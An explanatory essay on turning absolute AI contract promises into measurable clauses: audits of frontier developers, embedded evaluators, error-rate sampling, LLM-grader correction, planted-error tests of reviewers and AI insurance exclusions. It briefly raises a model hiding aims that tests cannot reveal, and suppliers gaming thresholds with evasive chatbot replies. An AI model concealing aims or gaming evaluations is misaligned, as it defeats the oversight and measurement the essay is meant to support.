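A buyer may need several of these documents. A hospital might want both a SOC 2 report on how a supplier protects patient data and a sample test of how often the supplier's summaries are wrong, because neither can replace the other.

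### Auditing the frontier developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on their criteria, because if a developer's safety framework promises "strong security" for its models, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. ICAEW's remedy for a vague law would help here. Management writes down its interpretation of the requirement, and the auditor reports against both. For example, a developer might specify that "strong" means two people must approve every copy made of a model's weights. The auditor could then check the approval records, and readers could judge whether the rule was strict enough.

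Two developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, comparing them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

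Embedded evaluators can see things that outside testers of a finished model cannot, such as whether staff followed up on an alert. This matters because a model's good behavior in tests cannot rule out hidden aims. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. The companies have good reasons to redact some material, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use. But evaluators should at least disclose where they had to leave something out and whether it affected their conclusions, because readers can't judge a redaction they can't see. A delay matters most if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

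An evaluator's report is also not an attestation unless it measures a stated claim against suitable criteria. Without such criteria, an evaluator is free to follow up anything suspicious and may find problems that nobody thought to write a criterion for. But such a report does not certify that there were no serious problems, even if it describes none.

### What readers think an audit means

Accounting scholars use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers expect of them. New York City's law produced such a gap almost immediately. *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*, Mayuga's 2025 testimony as the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, accurately described the law as banning a tool "unless the tool has been subject to a bias audit". A tool can meet that condition even if it does badly in the audit.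 But 2023 news coverage quoted by Gerchick and colleagues said companies would have to prove their software "is free from racial and gender bias".

Some vendors and auditors have encouraged the misunderstanding. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no failing result in any of that auditor's published audits. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

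Telling readers to look at the tables is not enough. The students in the Cornell study often could not find an audit in half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they collected explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. To correct readers who think a bias audit certifies fairness, the auditor could write at the top of the report, "We calculated how often this tool selected applicants of each sex and race, but we did not test whether it selected the right people." Clearer writing would still not give outside verifiers the access that Seth and Sankarapu think some laws presuppose.

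## Writing clauses that can be measured

A drafter can make most absolute clauses measurable by deciding which failure matters, how often it may happen and how someone will check. Vorys warns customers who want certainty from generative AI that they "will need to bend", for example by asking for procedures "designed to" achieve accuracy. That wording would commit the supplier only to an effort, whereas a stated error rate commits it to a result that it can meet and a tester can check.

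### Seven decisions, in order

Suppose a broadband company is buying a chatbot that answers customers' questions from the company's help pages.

1. Name the harm. The company mainly fears that customers will pay fees they do not owe or miss a deadline to cancel. A chatbot that gets the history of the modem wrong causes neither, so the clause can ignore that mistake.

2. Define the failure so that two reviewers agree on it. The company can try out a definition by having two people grade the same answers separately, but the trial set needs plenty of failures. If each reviewer flags two answers out of 100 and they flag different ones, they agree on 96% of the answers without having agreed on a single failure.

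3. State the population of uses, such as every answer the chatbot gives customers in a quarter. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes guidance from February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample of that population. The company needs the second, since its customers will not stick to the test questions.

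4. Fix the sampling, the metric, the threshold and the confidence level together, because a stricter threshold needs a larger sample. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a power analysis, a calculation of how many test items an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size.

5. Decide who tests and how often. The supplier can run its own checks, but someone else should draw the sample that settles a dispute. If the supplier adjusts the chatbot after seeing its test results, the tester needs fresh questions for the final score. NAAIMES counts reusing the old ones among the most common and consequential mistakes.

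6. List the events that trigger a retest. A model update is the obvious one. New instructions or a new search system can change the answers just as much. So can a new hosting company, because two companies may run the same model with materially different capabilities.

7. Set the consequence of a breach, and make sure the supplier's disclaimer does not cancel it. Vorys suggests that suppliers answer a customer's warranties by refusing to guarantee that output is "complete, correct, accurate, or appropriate". If a contract contains both that sentence and an error limit, the parties will argue about which one prevails.

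### Redrafting "no hallucinations"

The clause that Vorys offers customers promises that output "will not contain" hallucinations. The broadband company could replace it with this:

> Each quarter, fewer than 0.5% of Answers shall contain a Material Error. An Answer is any reply to a customer that does not decline the question. A Material Error is a statement about a price, a fee, a deadline or a right to cancel that contradicts the Company's published terms on the day of the reply. The parties shall jointly appoint a Tester, who shall draw 2,000 Answers at random from the quarter's logs. Two reviewers shall grade each Answer separately, and a third shall settle disagreements. The Supplier meets the limit if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of Material Errors is below 0.5%. The Chatbot shall also decline fewer than 10% of questions that the published terms answer. The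 Tester shall check this in the same way on 1,000 such questions. The Tester shall repeat both tests within 30 days of any change to the model, its instructions, its search system or its host. If the Supplier misses either limit, it shall fix the fault and pay for another test within 30 days. If it misses again, the Company may end the contract and recover its unused fees. The Supplier shall correct every Material Error it learns of within two working days, even if it meets the limit. This clause overrides any disclaimer of accuracy.

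A supplier would meet the limit with at most four Material Errors in 2,000 Answers. A supplier whose true error rate is 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time, but one at 0.2% would fail more than a third of its tests. A supplier therefore needs a true error rate well below the limit before it signs.

To settle a dispute, the parties would need the logged questions and answers, a record of the random draw, both reviewers' grades and a dated copy of the published terms. Without the dated copy, nobody could show whether the chatbot misstated a fee or the company changed it later.

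The clause concerns the supplier's performance over thousands of answers, which a tester can sample. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document because it is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings". This is right about a lawyer's duty to check a particular brief, which remains even if the average error rate is low, but it does not apply to the clause.

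### Redrafting "always grounded"

CustomGPT's advertisement promised "the exact sources behind every answer". A measurable version could read:

> In each quarter, fewer than 2% of Answers shall be Unsupported. An Answer is Unsupported if it contains any factual statement that does not follow from the passage it cites. The Supplier shall log that passage with the Answer. The Tester shall draw 1,500 Answers at random and grade them as for Material Errors. The Supplier meets the limit if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is below 2%, and breaches it if the one-sided 95% lower bound is above 2%. Otherwise, the Tester shall grade another 4,500 random Answers, and the Supplier meets the limit if no more than 2% of those 4,500 are Unsupported. For each breach, the Supplier shall refund 10% of the quarter's fees. After two breaches in a year, the Company may end the contract. The retest and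 disclaimer terms for Material Errors also apply here.

Suppose the reviewers find 15 Unsupported Answers among the 1,500, a rate of 1.0%. The upper bound is then about 1.5%, so the supplier has met the 2% limit. The same result would not show that the supplier had met a 1% limit, because the upper bound is above 1%. The reviewers could show that only if they found eight or fewer Unsupported Answers.

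A smaller sample can also support a 2% limit, but good suppliers will often fail the test by bad luck.

| Answers graded | Most Unsupported Answers allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,500 | 20 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 83 | Over 99% |

With 1,500 Answers, up to 20 failures meet the 2% limit and 40 or more breach it. A result between 21 and 39 is compatible with a true failure rate above or below the limit, so the clause provides for a second sample. Without one, results in this range would count against the supplier, and a supplier with a true rate of 1.5% would fail about two tests in three.

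The logged passages would settle most disputes. The Stanford researchers did not have such passages when they tested legal tools. The clause sets the rate per Answer because a rate per statement would look much lower.

Neither redraft covers omissions. A chatbot could correctly explain how to cancel and cite the right page, but still leave out the £60 fee. As *From Process to Evidence* points out, nothing in the output shows what is missing, so a reviewer has to redo the work to find it. The company can make omissions checkable by listing what a complete answer must contain. For cancellation, the list might include the notice period, the fee and how to return the router.

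### When software does the grading

At three minutes per answer, one reviewer needs 75 hours to grade 1,500 answers, so many companies will want an LLM to do it. An LLM grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. The share it flags overall is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

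Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 4% of answers as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is then (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02/0.88, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,500 answers, the grader flags 60, of which about 31 are unsupported and 29 are false alarms, and it misses about three unsupported answers. Without the correction, the supplier's score would be twice the limit.

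*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians published in 1978 for imperfect tests. (The paper counts correct answers instead of failures, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.) A company estimates both figures by having people grade some of the answers the LLM graded.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as those estimates. If the grader's specificity were 99%, the same 4% would imply a true rate of about 3.4%, and if it were 97%, about 1.1%. Checking the grader on 200 supported answers cannot reliably distinguish these specificities, yet the difference determines whether the true rate meets a 2% limit. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, which uses a weaker grader, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points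 takes about 200 human-labeled answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the correction divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. A company that reuses its estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity after the chatbot's model changes also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on the new model's answers.

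LLM graders have particular trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes five kinds of fix that researchers tried on graders of clinical notes. None of them made the graders usable for finding omissions in a single note.

For failures this rare, an LLM grader works best as an alarm. The company can run it every week and investigate if the rate jumps, but people should grade the sample used to decide whether the supplier owes a refund.

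### Redrafting "no bias"

Mountain Vector's policy states that "AI must not be biased or discriminatory". Vorys's "legally actionable bias" is narrower, but the parties may need a court to tell them whether it occurred. An employer that buys a tool for screening job applicants could instead choose one measure of fairness:

> Among applicants whom the Panel judges suitable, the Tool's rejection rates for women and men shall differ by less than five percentage points. The Panel consists of three recruiters who apply the criteria in the Schedule by majority vote, without knowing an applicant's sex or the Tool's decision. Each year, and within 60 days of any change to the Tool's model or scoring rules, an independent Tester shall draw applications at random, including ones the Tool rejected, until the Panel has found 2,000 suitable women and 2,000 suitable men. The Supplier meets the limit if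 the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. Otherwise, the Supplier shall switch off automatic rejection until the Tool meets the limit. This clause does not limit anyone's rights under discrimination law.

This measure protects suitable people from wrongful rejection, which is the harm the employer named. It does not equalize overall selection rates or the quality of the tool's picks. The employer would need separate limits for race, age and disability.

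The sample has to be large because a comparison combines the uncertainty of two rates. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants in each group, so there is no real difference between them. With 2,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, and the tool would pass about 95% of the time. With 1,000 per group, it would fail about 40% of the time. With 400, it could not pass, because the margin of error would exceed five points.

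If a quarter of applicants are suitable, the Panel must read about 16,000 applications. Reading that many is realistic only for a supplier that tests once on behalf of many employers. Doubling the limit to ten points would cut the sample to a quarter of that size, but many applicants would think ten points is too much.

The evidence in a dispute would be the Panel's votes, the written criteria, the Tool's logged decisions and the record of the random draw. The losing side would probably challenge the criteria. If "suitable" means resembling people the company hired before, the Panel may repeat the bias the clause is meant to detect.

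### Planted errors and human reviewers

The value of a promise that a person will check every output depends on the share of errors that person catches. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. An auditor can work through a checklist or test whether the oversight works in practice. The most direct way to test it is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

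Airports have used planted-error tests for years. Software inserts X-ray images of knives, guns and bombs into pictures of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. The screeners' scores predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, so a planted-error test can measure more than skill at spotting planted errors.

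The broadband company could use the same method to test staff who approve AI-drafted letters. Suppose it plants 200 wrong fees among 7,000 letters, and the staff catch 160. Their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. If 2% of the AI's own letters contain a wrong fee, about 0.4% of letters will still reach customers with one. The company could then promise that its reviewers catch at least 70% of planted fee errors, which is much more informative than promising that "a human checks everything".

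It must also keep the planted errors from reaching customers. At the airport, the system immediately showed the screener whether a suspected item was planted. If it was, the screener checked the bag again with the item removed. Before a letter goes out, software that plants errors in it should likewise remove any the reviewer missed.

Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. A small team should therefore measure its joint catch rate rather than rank its members.

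People also tend to miss things they rarely see. Planting errors makes them more common, so the test may improve the performance it measures. A company that runs the test for a month and then stops should not assume its reviewers will stay as alert.

Reviewers' catch rates vary too much between tasks for a company to rely on a rate measured elsewhere. In a test described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in a set of 200 radiology reports, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

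AI reviewers can help, though they share some blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the pooled result may include many.

Reviewers' beliefs about the AI also affect how carefully they check its work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that was wrongly told that 3% of drafts had errors, when 30% did, made about seven fewer checks per draft. People may react differently, but a very low advertised error rate, like the one Pieces claimed, could have the same effect on customers' reviewers. Warnings seem to have the opposite effect. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*,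 researchers gave 72 physicians ChatGPT's advice on six cases, after deliberately adding errors to the advice for three of them. Physicians who also saw an estimate of the advice's reliability in each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

### Limits that software can enforce exactly

A supplier can safely promise that something will never happen when ordinary software makes the decision. A chatbot that may issue refunds will never pay more than £50 if the payment system rejects larger amounts, whatever the model writes. Software can also withhold any answer that does not link to a current help page. An auditor can confirm such a rule by reading the code and trying to get around the rule, as long as every reply must pass through the check.

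Rules also catch some things that a language model overlooks. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a test with 27 defects planted in the materials for a medical paper. An LLM reviewer with a single general prompt found 11. It missed a duplicated reference and a placeholder where page numbers should have been, which simple software can detect. But a rule can only check what its author can define exactly, so it can guarantee that an answer has a source but not that the source supports the answer.

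A rule against answers without a source leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose the broadband chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month and finds a help page for 8,000 of them. The rule blocks answers to the other 2,000. If the model would have answered those from memory and been right 60% of the time, the rule stops 800 wrong answers and 1,200 right ones. If every refused customer then phones the company, at £4 a call, the rule costs £8,000 a month, or £10 for each wrong answer it prevents. That is worth paying if a typical wrong answer costs £15 to put right, but not if it costs £2. The company can reduce the cost of the rule by writing more help pages.

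### Guarantees that pay, and insurers that exclude

A measured threshold lets a third party back a promise financially. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025) describes a performance guarantee, backed by a consortium of reinsurers, that the start-up Armilla offers to AI vendors. According to Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners, the guarantee pays when a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". Under ordinary professional liability insurance, Giuliano explains, the customer would have to sue the vendor to access the coverage.

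A missed limit is uncertain enough to insure, whereas a promise of no errors is too likely to be broken. If an insurer estimates a 4% chance of a missed limit in a year and caps the payment at £250,000, its expected cost is at most £10,000, and it can set a premium. The customer still has to check what counts as a loss and what the cap is. Weldon also quotes Jim Olsen of ModelOp, an AI governance company, who calls the idea novel but early.

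Insurers of more general business risks have been moving away from covering AI. Commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and claims such as libel, mostly did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers therefore absorbed AI losses they had never priced, a situation coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the organization that drafts the industry's standard US forms introduced optional exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

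Insurers adopted these exclusions quickly. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and others had filed to use the standard forms or their own versions by April. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states, though these records do not show how many businesses have lost cover. An earlier article, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), reports that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) was available to replace the lost cover.

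The insurers have reason to be cautious because, as Lyons points out, one badly adjusted AI inspection system can pass a whole run of defective products and lead to thousands of claims. Similarly, one bad model update could make a vendor miss its guaranteed performance limits for every customer at once.

But "arising out of" is as hard to apply as many of the promises in AI contracts. Suppose the broadband company's AI drafts a safety leaflet, an engineer rewrites half of it, and a customer who follows it gets an electric shock. The insurer and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Policies that do not mention AI are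 no safer to rely on. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers remain silent on AI, which could lead to disputed claims.

A buyer should therefore ask for the supplier's insurance policy and read the exclusions before relying on the supplier's promise to pay. The buyer should also check its own policy. A guarantee that covers financial loss may not cover the electric shock, and a general liability policy with CG 40 47 may not cover it either.

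### Objections to thresholds

Suppliers will game any threshold they can predict. If they know the test questions, they can train the chatbot on them, which was also a weakness of China's pass marks. Keeping the questions secret helps. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Sampling real customers' conversations is better still, because suppliers then have no separate test to prepare for.

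One subtler way to game the limits is to have a chatbot answer every question about charges with "fees may apply", which avoids false statements but helps nobody. The reviewers can count such replies as refusals, which the first redraft limits. The risk of gaming justifies setting more than one limit and revising them, but not returning to absolute clauses, which a supplier can ignore because it has no way to comply.

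A more troubling objection is that a stated error rate seems to license harm. If the broadband chatbot gives 200,000 answers a year, a limit of 0.5% allows nearly 1,000 material errors, and each may cost a customer money. The limit does not make those errors lawful or remove the customers' own claims, and a promise of zero errors would not have prevented them. Still, staff may treat the limit as a budget and stop working on errors once the error rate is below it, so the first redraft requires the supplier to correct every error it learns of.

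An average error rate can also be much lower than the rate for one group of customers. If a tenth of the answers are in Polish and they contain all the errors, an overall rate of 0.5% means a rate of 5% for customers who write in Polish. The company should set a separate limit for any group that the system is likely to serve badly.

Some harms seem to deserve an absolute ban. Nobody would want a contract that lets a chatbot encourage suicide in up to 0.01% of conversations with teenagers. For harms like this, a drafter can absolutely ban specific conduct by the supplier, such as releasing a model that has not passed the agreed tests. Where ordinary software can block the outcome, the contract should require that too. It can also set a fixed consequence for a single failure, such as suspending the service until an investigator finds the cause.

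Small organizations often do not have the staff time for these tests. Two reviewers grading 1,500 answers at three minutes each need 150 hours, which a housing charity with ten staff does not have. Grading 150 answers would take 15 hours, but with a sample that small, even a supplier with an error rate of 1% would fail a test of the 2% limit more than three-quarters of the time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, suggests that automated tests may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. NAAIMES says it is still an open question which steps such organizations should put first. In August, NIST (2026) announced a framework for assessments that organizations can adapt to their own uses, though someone still has to carry out the assessments.

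The best answer is probably for charities to pool their grading. Thirty charities that use the same chatbot could each grade 50 answers, for a combined sample of 1,500. That would support a claim about the group as a whole, though one charity with unusual questions might have a much higher error rate. Each charity could also write 20 questions about the mistakes it fears most and ask them again after every update. One wrong answer about an eviction deadline would be reason enough to switch the chatbot off, though 20 correct answers would not prove that the error rate is low.
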